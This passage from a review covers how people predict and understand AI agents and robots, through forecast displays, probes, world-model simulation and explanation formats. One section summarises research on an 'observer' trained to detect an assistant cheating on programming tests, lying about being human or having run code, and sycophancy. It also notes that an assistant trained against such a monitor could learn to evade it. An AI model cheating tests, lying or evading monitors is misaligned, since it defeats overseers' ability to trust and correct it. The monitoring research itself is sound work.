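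Fewer studies test what people know, and their results are less clear. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a phone display that shows a robot's goal, route and safety zone. The 58 participants averaged 86.5% on questions about the robot and its surroundings, but the university's account mentions no group without the display, so we can't tell from the score whether the display improved their understanding.

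*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of showing people a robot dog's path. Thirty people worked with the robot in a cluttered room laid out like a disaster site. Half wore augmented-reality glasses that drew arrows on the floor for 4.5 metres ahead of the robot, and half saw the same arrows on a phone map. Three times during the task, the researchers blanked the display and asked participants what was happening and what would happen next.

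At the first stop, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. The glasses didn't help people answer questions about what the robot would do next, such as which part of the room it would enter. They also didn't make people more aware of other hazards, such as a remote-controlled car. Eye tracking showed that people with glasses looked less at the map, but much of that attention shifted to the graphics on the floor.

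The forecast can't have been wrong, because a researcher was driving the robot along a fixed route. Showing people an accurate path does not guarantee that they will remember it or work out where it leads. But everyone in the study could see the path, so the results don't show how people would have done without it.

How far ahead to forecast depends on what the person has to do. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, described earlier, found that hearing the final steps first helped people identify a robot's goal. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), which studied people meeting a robot head-on in a hallway, movements that signalled which side the robot would pass on helped coordination more than movements that signalled its destination. A forecast of three actions may therefore be enough for someone avoiding a collision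 with a robot, but too short for someone planning an afternoon around its deliveries.

A display can also show what the robot expects the person to do. In the virtual-reality study *Your Way Or My Way*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2023) drew the robot's prediction of the pedestrian's path beside the robot's own path. This raised trust and helped people understand the robot. It should also let a pedestrian notice when the robot has misjudged where she is going.

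Arrows may not be the best way to show a forecast. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a robot dog and asked what it would do next. With no signal, about 14% of answers were right, roughly what guessing among the six options would give. Accuracy rose to 44% when the robot leaned or gestured, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text. The words gave the answer ("TURNING LEFT"), and the study did not test a drawn path. Still, software can put a forecast into words as easily as it can draw an arrow, so both are worth testing.

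All these formats can also show a wrong forecast. In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) asked people to guess which of six coloured squares a robot arm would reach for. A screen on the robot showed eyes looking at the target, arrows pointing to it, or nothing. The researchers programmed the cues in advance so they could control when the cues were wrong. They ran the experiment twice, with 42 people each time.

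People who saw the eyes chose the right square about 0.6 seconds sooner than those who saw no cue, averaged over each session. Arrows had a smaller effect, which was significant only when the researchers pooled the two studies and excluded trials that followed an error. Accuracy was high in every group, because anyone unsure could wait and watch the arm.

Midway through, the cues pointed to the wrong square twice in a row. Participants in both cue groups then made predictions more slowly, and the clear advantage of the eyes disappeared for the next six trials. It partly returned once the cues were reliable again. Two errors in a row are not unusual for a predictor that gets 60% or 78% of actions right, so people using one may be this cautious much of the time. Wang and colleagues' players still benefited at those accuracies, perhaps because ignoring a doubtful arrow did them little harm.

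People also need to know what the cue means. In an earlier version of the arm experiment, reported in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, the eyes drew people's gaze to the target but didn't speed up their predictions. The researchers hadn't explained that the cues showed the robot's next target, and many participants later said they hadn't actively used them. For the later studies, the team explained the cues, made their directions easier to tell apart, and demonstrated them before the task.

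## Forecasting from plans, internal states and simulation

The cooking-game predictor learned from recorded play and used no information from inside the agent. A developer with access to the agent can also forecast its behavior from its plan or its network's activity, or by running its policy in a simulator.

If the delivery robot has a route planner, software can pass the planner's current list of steps to a predictor. If a neural network steers the robot, a second network can learn to read the coming turns from the first one's *activity*, meaning the numbers it computes on the way from the camera image to the next movement. The developer can also put a copy of the robot's policy into a world model and see where it goes:

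*a*₀ = π(*s*₀), *s*₁ = *W*(*s*₀, *a*₀), *a*₁ = π(*s*₁), and so on

Here π is the policy, *W* is the world model, each *s* is a state, and each *a* is an action. Because π is the agent's actual policy, any error in the forecast must come from the world model or from chance.

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried all three sources on four agents trained to play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents differ in how much they plan.

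| Agent | How it picks a move | What the predictor received from inside it |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches possible futures in a learned world model | The possible future it examined most often |
| Thinker | Uses a learned world model in a way it has also learned | All the futures it examined, with a summary of the search |
| DRC | Has no world model, but runs several rounds of computation per move and behaves as if it plans | Its network's activity in each round |
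| IMPALA | Has no world model and shows no sign of planning | The activity of one late layer of its network |

The predictor was another neural network. Given the board and the move the agent was about to make, it forecast the five moves after that. A forecast counted as correct only if all five moves were right. The team trained the network on up to 50,000 recorded moves and tested it on 10,000 others.

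### What access to a plan added

The predictor was right about MuZero 40% of the time when given only the board and the current move, and 87% of the time with MuZero's plan, a normalised gain of 0.78. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The scoring is strict. If errors were independent, 40% would correspond to about 83% accuracy per move, and 87% to about 97%.

A plan can still mislead people, because MuZero searches again after every move and may then switch to a different route. A trained predictor can account for such changes, unlike a display that only copies the plan.

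The activity of DRC and IMPALA improved predictions only moderately. Chung and colleagues suggest it helped because it may contain a plan, or because it may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The second explanation probably accounts for at least some of the gain, since IMPALA's activity helped even though IMPALA doesn't seem to plan.

This study used a neural network trained on thousands of examples, rather than people, to read the plans. The scores therefore measure how much information the plans contain, not how well people would understand them. A person could probably follow MuZero's plan if an interface drew it as arrows, but couldn't use DRC's raw activity, which is a long list of numbers.

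### Reading a plan from a network's activity

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a DRC agent's activity contains a plan, and that software can turn it into arrows. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's activity, to predict whether the agent would step onto each square of the board again and from which side, and whether it would push a box off that square and in which direction. Each probe used only the activity for that square and had just 160 adjustable numbers, yet it did far better than a similar classifier that used the board.

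The probes' answers usually form connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn together. The answers became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it more time to compute.

The team then tested whether the agent would follow a changed plan. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same place, and the agent normally took the short one. They altered its internal activity so that the probes would show "never step here" on the short route and an arrow towards the long one. The agent then took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. The arrows therefore show something the agent uses to choose its actions.

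This method suits DRC unusually well because DRC's layers keep the layout of the board. The researchers also had to guess in advance which facts the agent would track.

Reading a plan from a language model has been harder. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes written as text. Their best decoder identified the model's next move 66% of the time from internal activity recorded after the model had reasoned, and 42% of the time from activity recorded before. The best result for five moves in a row was 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for guessing, and it came from activity recorded before the reasoning. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode but later moves harder.

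The gap between 7.3% and MuZero's 87% exaggerates the difference between the agents. Arghal and colleagues' decoder didn't have the maze as input and had to predict all the moves at once, so it could do little to work out a route itself. The language model also picks one move at a time, so it may not have chosen its fifth move when it makes its first.

The same activity gave some insight into the model's mistakes. Arghal and colleagues used it to reconstruct a rough map of where the model seemed to place itself, the walls and the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this map. It would help a supervisor to know that an agent is wrong about where the goal is. But there are only four directions, so some wrong moves would be right on the map by chance, even if it didn't match the model's own picture of the maze.

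### Running the agent in a world model

For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues also trained a world model and ran each agent in it for five steps. The predictor did even better with these simulated moves than with the plans of MuZero and Thinker.

The world model was almost perfect in this game, and the agents always took the move they rated most probable, so the five simulated moves were nearly always the five real ones and the predictor could copy them. Unlike a plan, a simulation also includes decisions the agent has not yet worked out.

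The team didn't simulate MuZero or Thinker. These agents look ahead before every move, so a five-step simulation would have needed a world model that stayed accurate for ten steps. The study therefore compares the plans of two agents with simulations of two others, so it can't show whether plans or simulations would be better for the same agent.

Chung and colleagues next made the world model unreliable in three ways and looked at what it predicted.

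| Change | What went wrong in the predicted boards |
|---|---|
| A much smaller world model | The agent pushed a box through a wall, and a coloured square disappeared |
| A quarter of the agent's moves, chosen at random, had no effect | The agent gradually faded from the picture |
| The agent appeared up to one square from its true position | The agent vanished |

Forecasts of actions generally lost less accuracy when they used plans than when they used simulation. In a simulation, the policy has to respond to the predicted board. If that board has no player on it, the policy wasn't trained on anything like it and may take any action, which then produces another odd board. A planner can tolerate more error, because MuZero only needs its world model to rank the options well, not to represent the board accurately. A planner also acts on the plan it made with the faulty model, so the plan is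 still evidence of what it will do.

A single forecast is unreliable when moves can fail at random. If each move has a 75% chance of taking effect, the chance that five in a row do is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The world model in this experiment always predicted one outcome, so it couldn't represent these probabilities. With a model that did, a developer could run the simulation many times and show how often each route occurs.

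Even small errors add up, as *SC3-Eval* (2026) describes for video models of robots. A world model that makes a serious error in 1% of steps has about a 95% chance of completing five steps without one, but only a 37% chance of completing a hundred. Simulation might therefore predict the delivery robot's next turn well but its whole trip badly.

### Forecasting events

People often care less about an agent's exact moves than about whether something will happen, such as the robot entering the lift. Chung and colleagues tested this by colouring one random empty square blue and predicting whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. They scored the forecasts with F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct (precision) with the share of events that the forecasts caught (recall):

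F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Plans helped here too, but the internal activity of DRC and IMPALA did not. The blue square had no effect on the reward, so the agents probably learned to ignore it. The world models included it because the team trained them to reproduce the whole board. With an accurate world model, simulation gave excellent forecasts of the event.

With the unreliable world models, plans did better in some cases and simulation in others. Chung and colleagues suspect that the world models often got the event itself wrong, in which case knowing the agent's moves would not help much.

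A developer should therefore check that the source contains the information people want. If the robot's training never rewarded or penalised it for using the lift, its network may carry little information about the lift, even if a probe can accurately predict the robot's next turn from that network.

### Simulating robots with cameras, and language models

Chung and colleagues doubted that simulation would suit agents that rely on cameras, because the world model would have to predict the images. Video models have since made such simulation practical for some purposes. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) ran robot policies in a video model and had a second model score their progress. The correlation between these scores and results from real robots was 0.989, where 1 is perfect.

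This shows that simulation can rank policies by how well they perform, which is easier than forecasting a robot's next movement. Simulations also tend to overestimate success. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline models often showed a robot completing its task after a failed grasp. The paper's own model reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

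*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, adds that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. Someone supervising the delivery robot mainly needs to know when it will drop the parcel, so a simulator that shows it succeeding when it would actually drop the parcel could be worse than having no simulator.

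Simulating a language model that only writes text requires no world model, because a developer can let it finish the same reply many times and count the outcomes. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had a model finish its reply ten times from the end of each sentence of its reasoning. In one example, the model had a 70% chance of complying with a request if its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to" and a 40% chance if it began "Alright, so I need to".

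Depending on the model and the behaviour tested, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to both possible outcomes within ten replies, so a single simulated reply can be a poor forecast.

Finishing every reply ten times is too slow for everyday use, so Kortukov and colleagues trained probes to estimate the result from the model's activity. The probes identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time. Accuracy also depends on when the probe reads that activity. Esakkiraja and colleagues used classifiers to predict tool calls, and the classifiers' accuracy fell soon after the model began to reason but was almost perfect by the end.

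Developers can also simulate a model's use by many people. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes running a new model on realistic conversations to preview how it may behave after release. This can help a company decide whether to release the model, but it doesn't predict what the model is about to do for a particular user.

### An observer trained to answer questions

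All these forecasts answer questions that the developer chose in advance. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, published in November 2026, describes how to let people ask questions in their own words. The team added a third role, the *observer*, to conversations with the language model Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the user and the assistant. The observer runs on the same network as the assistant but answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The team could therefore train the observer only to be accurate, while the assistant also has to be helpful.

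In the first stage, the observer learned from about 45,000 written answers. For half of them, it saw only the user's request and a question about the reply the assistant had yet to give, such as "What phrase will the assistant use to begin its response?" Another language model had written the answer after reading five of the assistant's replies to that request, with instructions to make it fit at least four of them.

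The other half concerned replies the assistant had already given under a secret instruction, such as to sound like a disappointed museum educator. The observer saw the reply but not the instruction, and had to answer a question a reviewer might ask, such as whether the assistant had followed the user's request. About 15% of these answers mistakenly included a quotation from a different reply.

The second stage rewarded the observer for predictions that matched the assistant's behaviour. Most of the questions came from the method that Karvonen and colleagues developed for finding out which edits to a request change a model's reply. In one case, the assistant treated a garbled Spanish message as a greeting in 3 of 10 replies. The observer had to estimate how often it would do so if the user's second paragraph were missing. The team removed the paragraph, collected ten new replies and calculated

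reward = 1 − (*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the observer's estimate and *y* is the measured rate, adjusted slightly so that it is never exactly 0 or 1. The assistant treated the edited message as a greeting in 2 of 10 replies, which gives *y* ≈ 0.23. An estimate of 0.2 would earn a reward of 0.999, and an estimate of 0.9 would earn 0.55. The subtracted term is the squared distance used in the Brier score, so the observer does best on average by giving its true estimate.

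### How well the observer did

The team tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour:

- agreeing with a user against its own earlier judgement;
- giving a false answer when the user mentions a harmful purpose;
- cheating on programming tests;
- lying about being human or about having run some code;
- letting irrelevant stakes, such as a donation to charity, influence a numerical estimate.

The main measure was *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent case, with ties counting as half. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest replies score 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a lie with an honest reply, and the lie scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.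 AUROC measures only the ranking, so a high value doesn't mean that the scores are accurate probabilities or that false alarms will be rare when misbehaviour is rare.

In a separate test, each method had to predict features of a reply from the user's request alone. For "Tell me a dad joke", the options included opening with a greeting and going straight to the joke.

| Who answers | Mean AUROC for misbehaviour | Correct predictions of the reply |
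|---|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 | 63% |
| Assistant after separate training in honesty | 0.864 | Not reported |
| GLM-5.3, an outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 | 48% |
| Activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions from the assistant's activity | 0.796 | 71% |
| Assistant, asked directly | 0.776 | 58% |
| Two outside models given the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 | 43% (one model) |

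The observer did much better than the assistant did when asked directly. Its lead over the two outside models shows that the training data alone did not produce this advantage. (The main text gives 0.684 for the better of these models, but the detailed results show at most 0.663.)

Sharing a network with the assistant may give the observer information that outside models lack. A simpler possibility is that the observer predicts the assistant better because they are the same model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and the two outside models came from different families.

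In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained three open models to answer questions about their own behaviour, and all three improved. But a trained Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama model could. With a different pair of models, each model did have an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. For predicting a model's behaviour, general ability seems to matter at least as much as being that model.

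Without such training, strong models also make simple mistakes about themselves. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, a misleading sentence added to a maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts. When they showed GPT-5.5 both versions of the problem, it predicted that its answer would not change.

### Past and future behaviour

The score of 0.907 comes mostly from tests about what the assistant has already done. In several, the observer judges whether the assistant lied in its last reply. In others, it judges whether an earlier reply would have been different if the user had written something else. The programming test comes closest to supervising an agent, because the observer sees a proposed command before it runs and decides whether to stop it. The observer scored 0.985 on that test, but it had only 40 cases.

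When predicting a reply that didn't exist yet, the observer was right 63% of the time and the activation oracle 71%. The oracle's training had included this kind of question, which may explain part of its lead. Kortukov and colleagues found that probes trained to detect a behaviour in a finished answer were much worse at predicting it from earlier reasoning than probes trained to predict it. Their results suggest why a method that is good at judging past behaviour may be worse at forecasting. A developer who wants advance warnings should therefore test prediction separately from detection.

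Training an observer to predict future replies seems to help it judge past behaviour. An observer trained only on questions about future replies reached a mean AUROC of 0.878 on the misbehaviour tests, compared with 0.890 for one trained only on questions about past replies. An observer trained on a mixture of both did best.

### Answers in words, trained as predictions

The observer shares features with both explanations and forecasts. It answers whatever the person asks in words, as an explanation does, but its answers come from training against observed behaviour, as a forecast's do. Ordinary self-explanations are rarely checked against behaviour in this way, and people can't get answers to follow-up questions from a forecast shown as a trail of arrows.

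But the check covers only what the team could measure by running the assistant again. If the delivery robot had such an observer, the developer could test its answer to "Would it have gone left if the right corridor had been clear?" by clearing the corridor in a simulator. The developer couldn't test its answer to "Why did it go left?" this way. An observer might answer the first question correctly every time and still give a wrong reason for the second.

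The team also did not score the observer's longer written answers or test whether they help people. The score of 0.907 came from the probabilities the observer gave to short answers such as "yes" and "no", without reasoning first. When the observer reasoned and then wrote down a probability, its AUROC was 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822 under the same conditions. All the results come from one assistant model, whose replies in these tests did not include step-by-step reasoning.

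As a side effect, training the observer raised the assistant's mean AUROC from 0.776 to 0.892 when the team asked it directly about its conduct. The observer scored 0.899 on the same retrained assistant, so by then a separate role added little. The cause of the assistant's improvement is unclear. The skill may have carried over from the observer role, or the training may have changed the assistant's behaviour in ways that make misconduct easier to spot.

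This link between the roles also creates a risk that, if later training gave the assistant any bad habits, they might spread to the observer. The team advises developers not to reward or penalise the assistant based on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to behave in ways the observer fails to detect.

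## Studies that put several forms of explanation side by side

No published experiment appears to have given one group of people an agent's own reasons and another group an outside model's forecasts while keeping everything else the same. The closest experiments show people one agent through several displays and compare what they learn from each. The best-known of these predate 2025, and newer work has not made the missing comparison. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), for example, describes a trial in which 37 people saw explanations and 33 saw none, so the trial did not compare explanations with another form of help.

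### A robot that opens medicine bottles

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, built a robot that learned to open medicine bottles from 64 human demonstrations. Some bottles had safety caps, which come off only when pushed or pinched. The robot chose each action by combining a symbolic planner with a haptic model. The planner had learned which sequences of actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, tend to open a bottle. The haptic model used the forces on the gripper to predict what a human demonstrator would do next.

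The team randomly assigned students to five groups and analysed the results of 150 students. Everyone watched two videos, one in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. One group saw only the videos. Three groups also saw a live panel showing the planner's choices, the forces on the gripper, or both. The fifth group read a short summary at the end of each video of why the robot had succeeded or failed.

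Participants then rated their trust in the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle from 0 to 100. Finally, they watched a new video with no panels or text and, after each action, chose the robot's next one from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The averages below come from *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (2019), and the last column shows the share of the possible improvement that each kind of help produced.

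| What people saw with the first videos | Rated trust | Correct predictions | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 71.7 | 48.1% | – |
| Planner's choices and gripper forces | 82.6 | 64.4% | 31% |
| Planner's choices | 81.9 | 64.1% | 31% |
| Gripper forces | 75.7 | 54.1% | 12% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% | 22% |

People who read the text trusted the robot least, but they predicted its actions better than people who saw only the videos, and not significantly worse than the groups that saw the planner's choices. Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust and conclude that summary text is a poor way to gain trust. But the text improved predictions about 70% as much as the planner's panel did, a benefit that a designer who wants people to anticipate the robot would miss by looking only at the trust ratings.

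The evidence for the text is weaker than for the planner's panel. Five groups make ten pairs for each measure, and the paper tests pairs separately at the usual 5% level. With a standard correction for ten comparisons, only the better predictions of the two groups that saw the planner's choices would remain significant, and none of the differences in trust would.

The panel of gripper forces helped people little, although force information contributed a great deal to the robot's performance. On the bottle with the pinch cap, the haptic model alone did better than the planner alone. People watching the panel had to predict the robot's next move from red and green patches on a gripper.

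All three panels showed the robot's own decision process as it worked, so they were communicated explanations, not forecasts from a separate model. The panels were gone during the test, so the scores reflect what people had learned about the robot. In the cooking game, by contrast, players could see their arrows throughout. However, the robot's test video showed a successful attempt, so nobody had to foresee a failure.

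### One policy in four formats

A *decision tree* is a flowchart of questions that ends in an action. One for the delivery robot might begin with "Is the right corridor blocked?" and lead from "yes" to "go left". The tree is a readable model of the policy. A user can follow its branches to predict the action in the current situation or an imagined one, doing by hand what a predictor does.

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested this with a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane motorway. The car's policy was itself a decision tree three levels deep, so the tree people saw matched it exactly. A developer would have to fit a tree to the behaviour of an agent run by an ordinary neural network. Tambwekar and Gombolay warn that a fitted tree may only approximate the real policy,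 so someone could follow every branch correctly and still get the wrong answer.

The 231 participants, recruited online, each saw the policy in one of four formats:

- the tree itself;
- a paragraph that software generated from the tree with a template;
- a simplified and indented version of that text;
- a program made of if–else statements.

All four contained the same information. Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then saw four short clips and chose the car's next moves from five options, such as moving right and speeding up, and rated their confidence. Afterwards they answered the same four questions again, this time with access to the explanation.

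People predicted best with the tree. The researchers' regression puts its advantage at about 1.1 correct answers out of four over the basic paragraph and 1.3 over the simplified text. They also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

score = Σ (*c* × *δ*) after the explanation − Σ (*c* × *δ*) before it

Here *c* is confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and *δ* is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each sum covers the four questions. Someone who goes from a wrong answer with confidence 0.6 to a right answer with confidence 0.8 gains 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 on that question. Compared with the simplified text, the tree scored 2.5 points higher on this measure and the program scored 1.4 points higher.

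The plain count of correct predictions is easier to interpret than the confidence-weighted score. Under the weighted score, someone who was right both times but whose confidence rose from 0.4 to 0.8 gains 0.4 points without predicting any better. Unlike the Brier score, the weighted score also rewards overconfidence, because a person who thinks she is 60% likely to be right does best on average by claiming to be certain.

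Although participants did better with the tree, they rated the simplified text significantly more useful than either the tree or the program. They don't seem to have rated the tree lower because it was hard to use, since they found it, like both texts, easier to use than the program. The formats made no significant difference to rated trust.

These averages may not hold for every audience. Only 46 of the participants reported any computer science experience, and the more experience people had, the better the tree and the program did relative to the simplified text. One participant described the program as "functionally useless" for the task. A designer whose users are nurses or warehouse staff should test whether the tree works better than a paragraph for them.

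Another result from the study suggests that ratings respond to things unrelated to understanding. In the opening video, some participants saw the car crash and others saw it reach a finish line, although the same policy drove the car in both cases. Seeing the crash worsened participants' attitude towards the agent but did not affect their prediction scores.

Every participant received an explanation before the second attempt, so the study can rank the formats but can't show how much more any of them helped than a second attempt with no explanation.

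### Saliency maps and predicted rewards

An agent's own forecasts can also form part of an explanation. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple strategy game in which an agent controls a tank and repeatedly chooses what to attack. For each option, the agent estimates the future reward of six separate types, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones, and adds them up:

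*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the attack and each *Q*ᵢ is the predicted reward of one type. The agent picks the attack with the highest total. Suppose it expects +150 from enemy forts and −60 from friendly ones if it attacks a large fort, and +110 and −10 if it attacks a small one. The totals are 90 and 100, so it attacks the small fort. A chart with a bar for each reward type shows that the agent rejected the large fort because of the expected harm to friendly forts.

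The second display was a *saliency map*, which marks the parts of the situation that most affect the agent's estimates. The software changed one object at a time, for example by altering its health, and measured how much this affected a predicted reward. Objects with a larger effect appeared brighter.

The bars forecast rewards rather than moves, using the same estimates the agent uses to choose its moves. They are therefore a communicated explanation that includes a forecast, much like the projections on the robotic mule's display described earlier.

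The 124 participants were at Oregon State University, and none was majoring in computer science. One group saw the bars, one saw the saliency maps, one saw both, and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, people predicted what the agent would attack before they saw its choice and any explanation, so an explanation could help only with later decisions. At the end, they described in writing how the agent worked. The researchers scored the descriptions against four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, and a description with all four earned the full 100 marks.

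Only the group with both displays described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. The published statistics imply a difference of about 23 points. People seemed to learn different things from the two displays. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death had seen saliency maps. All eight who noticed that it overestimated the penalties for harming its own side had seen the bars. The estimates were too high because the agent sometimes attacked at random during training, and they still included penalties for accidents that it no longer caused.

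On a standard questionnaire, people who saw the bars rated mental demand about half a standard deviation higher than people who saw only saliency maps. People who saw both displays also felt more pressed for time than expected from the separate effects of the bars and the maps.

Knowing more about the agent did not reliably help people predict what it would do. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays did worst and the group with neither did best. In one of these decisions, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. A participant without explanations predicted this for that reason. A participant with both displays considered the agent's own health, which side each object was on and which enemies had more health, and chose the wrong target.

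The bars helped at other decisions. The agent ignored enemy tanks whenever it had another enemy to attack, but most people expected it to defend a friendly city from them. At one such decision, 77% of participants predicted the wrong action. People who had seen the bars did better at all three decisions with an enemy tank on the board. None of the six types of reward concerned tanks, which may be how these participants worked out that the agent didn't prioritize them.

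Anderson and colleagues did not test whether one group predicted better over the whole game. They argue, reasonably, that an average would hide effects in opposite directions, but with four groups and 14 decisions, some striking patterns will appear by chance. The study therefore supports fairly well the claims that the combination improved people's descriptions and that the bars took more effort. It is less certain that too much information caused the bad predictions.

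At four decisions, at least three-quarters of the people who got no explanation were still right. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand, which would spare people effort when a decision is easy. However, a user who is confident in a wrong answer may not think to ask.

### What people like and what helps them predict

A designer who relied on ratings would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the medicine-bottle study, the car study, and the *Ms. Pac-Man* experiment described earlier.

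The largest of these comparisons suggests that ratings track trust far better than they track performance. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked 286 people 14 common-sense questions about imaginary characters. A virtual agent suggested an answer each time and was right on nine. One group saw no explanations. The others saw one of seven formats, covering six kinds of explanation:

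- a sentence naming the most relevant feature of the question;
- a counterfactual, describing what would have to change for the second-likeliest answer to win;
- a decision tree;
- similar past cases with their answers;
- a table of how much each feature mattered;
- probabilities, either in a table or as the share of experts who had chosen each answer.

Participants filled in a 30-item questionnaire about how clear and useful the explanations were. Average scores ranged from 145 for the table of probabilities to 177 for counterfactuals, with 158 for no explanation. The table scored significantly lower than every other format, and counterfactuals were the only format to score significantly higher than no explanation. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed, trust or how often they took the agent's advice.

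People who rated the explanations more highly also trusted the agent more, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The correlation between their ratings and their accuracy was only 0.15, so the ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in accuracy ranks.

With about 36 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the formats, so its result doesn't prove that they are equally good. The researchers also wrote all the explanations by hand, and participants answered questions with the agent's help rather than predicting what it would do.

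One result suggests why the explanations people like are not always the ones that help them. People rated the sentence presenting the experts' votes above the table of probabilities, although the sentence contained less information. They may be judging explanations by how easy they are to read, which doesn't show whether an explanation will lead them to the right answer. A paragraph takes less work to read each time than a decision tree, but it may leave the reader with little to apply to the next situation.

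Newer studies show a gap between the explanations people prefer and the ones that help them most, but not on every measure. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 people preferred explanations in words to decision trees or maps of important features. The preference was mostly sound, since words were quicker to use than trees and led to better performance than the maps. However, people made fewer mistakes in a row with the trees. A run of mistakes suggests that someone keeps acting on a misunderstanding of the system, so this advantage of trees could matter more to a supervisor than speed.

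*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a new kind of summary of how a group of robots divides up its tasks with a set of side-by-side flowcharts, one for each robot. People answered more questions correctly with the new summary, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it. The paper suggests this is because people were used to flowcharts.

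In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 attempts by each of several agents at simple grid puzzles, converted the recordings into text and had a language model summarise how each agent behaves. People preferred these summaries to video highlights of the agents, and they were at least as good at identifying the agents from the summaries. Like the cooking-game forecasts, the summaries come from an outside observer of the agent's behaviour, but they take the form of explanations. Recognising an agent from a general description is easier than predicting what it will do next, so people may not do as well with the summaries when they have to make predictions.

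### Timing, amount and medium

Edmonds and colleagues attribute the success of the planner's panel to its symbolic content and its close link in time to the robot's actions. But the panel also differed from the text explanation in several other ways, any of which could account for the difference in trust. The text appeared after the video, while the panel was live. The text also gave less detail, used words instead of a diagram, and was written by the researchers. Most of the other studies have similar problems.

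| Comparison | Timing | Information | Medium | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edmonds and colleagues: planner's panel or text | Different | Different | Different | Robot's planner, or researchers' summary of its plan |
| Anderson and colleagues: bars or saliency maps | Same | Different | Graphics in both | Agent's network in both |
| Silva and colleagues: seven formats | Same | Different | Different | Researchers in all |
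| Towers and colleagues: four displays of *Ms. Pac-Man* | Same | Different | Different | Training records, or the agent's network |
| Tambwekar and Gombolay: four formats | Same | Same | Different | Same policy in all |

Only Tambwekar and Gombolay isolated a single factor, the medium of the explanation. Changing it made a difference of more than one correct answer in four, so a line on a map could help people more than a spoken reason simply because it is drawn.

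The timing of an explanation probably matters too. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) describes an earlier experiment with automated vehicles in which people received an explanation seven seconds before an action, one second before it, seven seconds after it, or not at all. Earlier explanations led to better understanding. This complicates comparisons of reasons with forecasts, because a forecast is only useful before the action, while researchers often show reasons afterwards, as Anderson and colleagues did. In such a study, forecasts could lead to better understanding just because people saw them earlier. A fair comparison would show both before the action.

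*Explainable robotic systems* also describes a study in which people reported understanding a robot better when it gave a constant level of information, while the medium made no significant difference. The study measured what people said they understood, not what they could predict, so it conflicts less with the car study than it seems to.

Differences in the amount of information may explain part of the *Ms. Pac-Man* results. The reward forecast that Towers and colleagues tested covered 40 steps, while the sentence about the next action covered one. The small gap between their results may therefore reflect how far ahead people could see more than any advantage of forecasts over descriptions.

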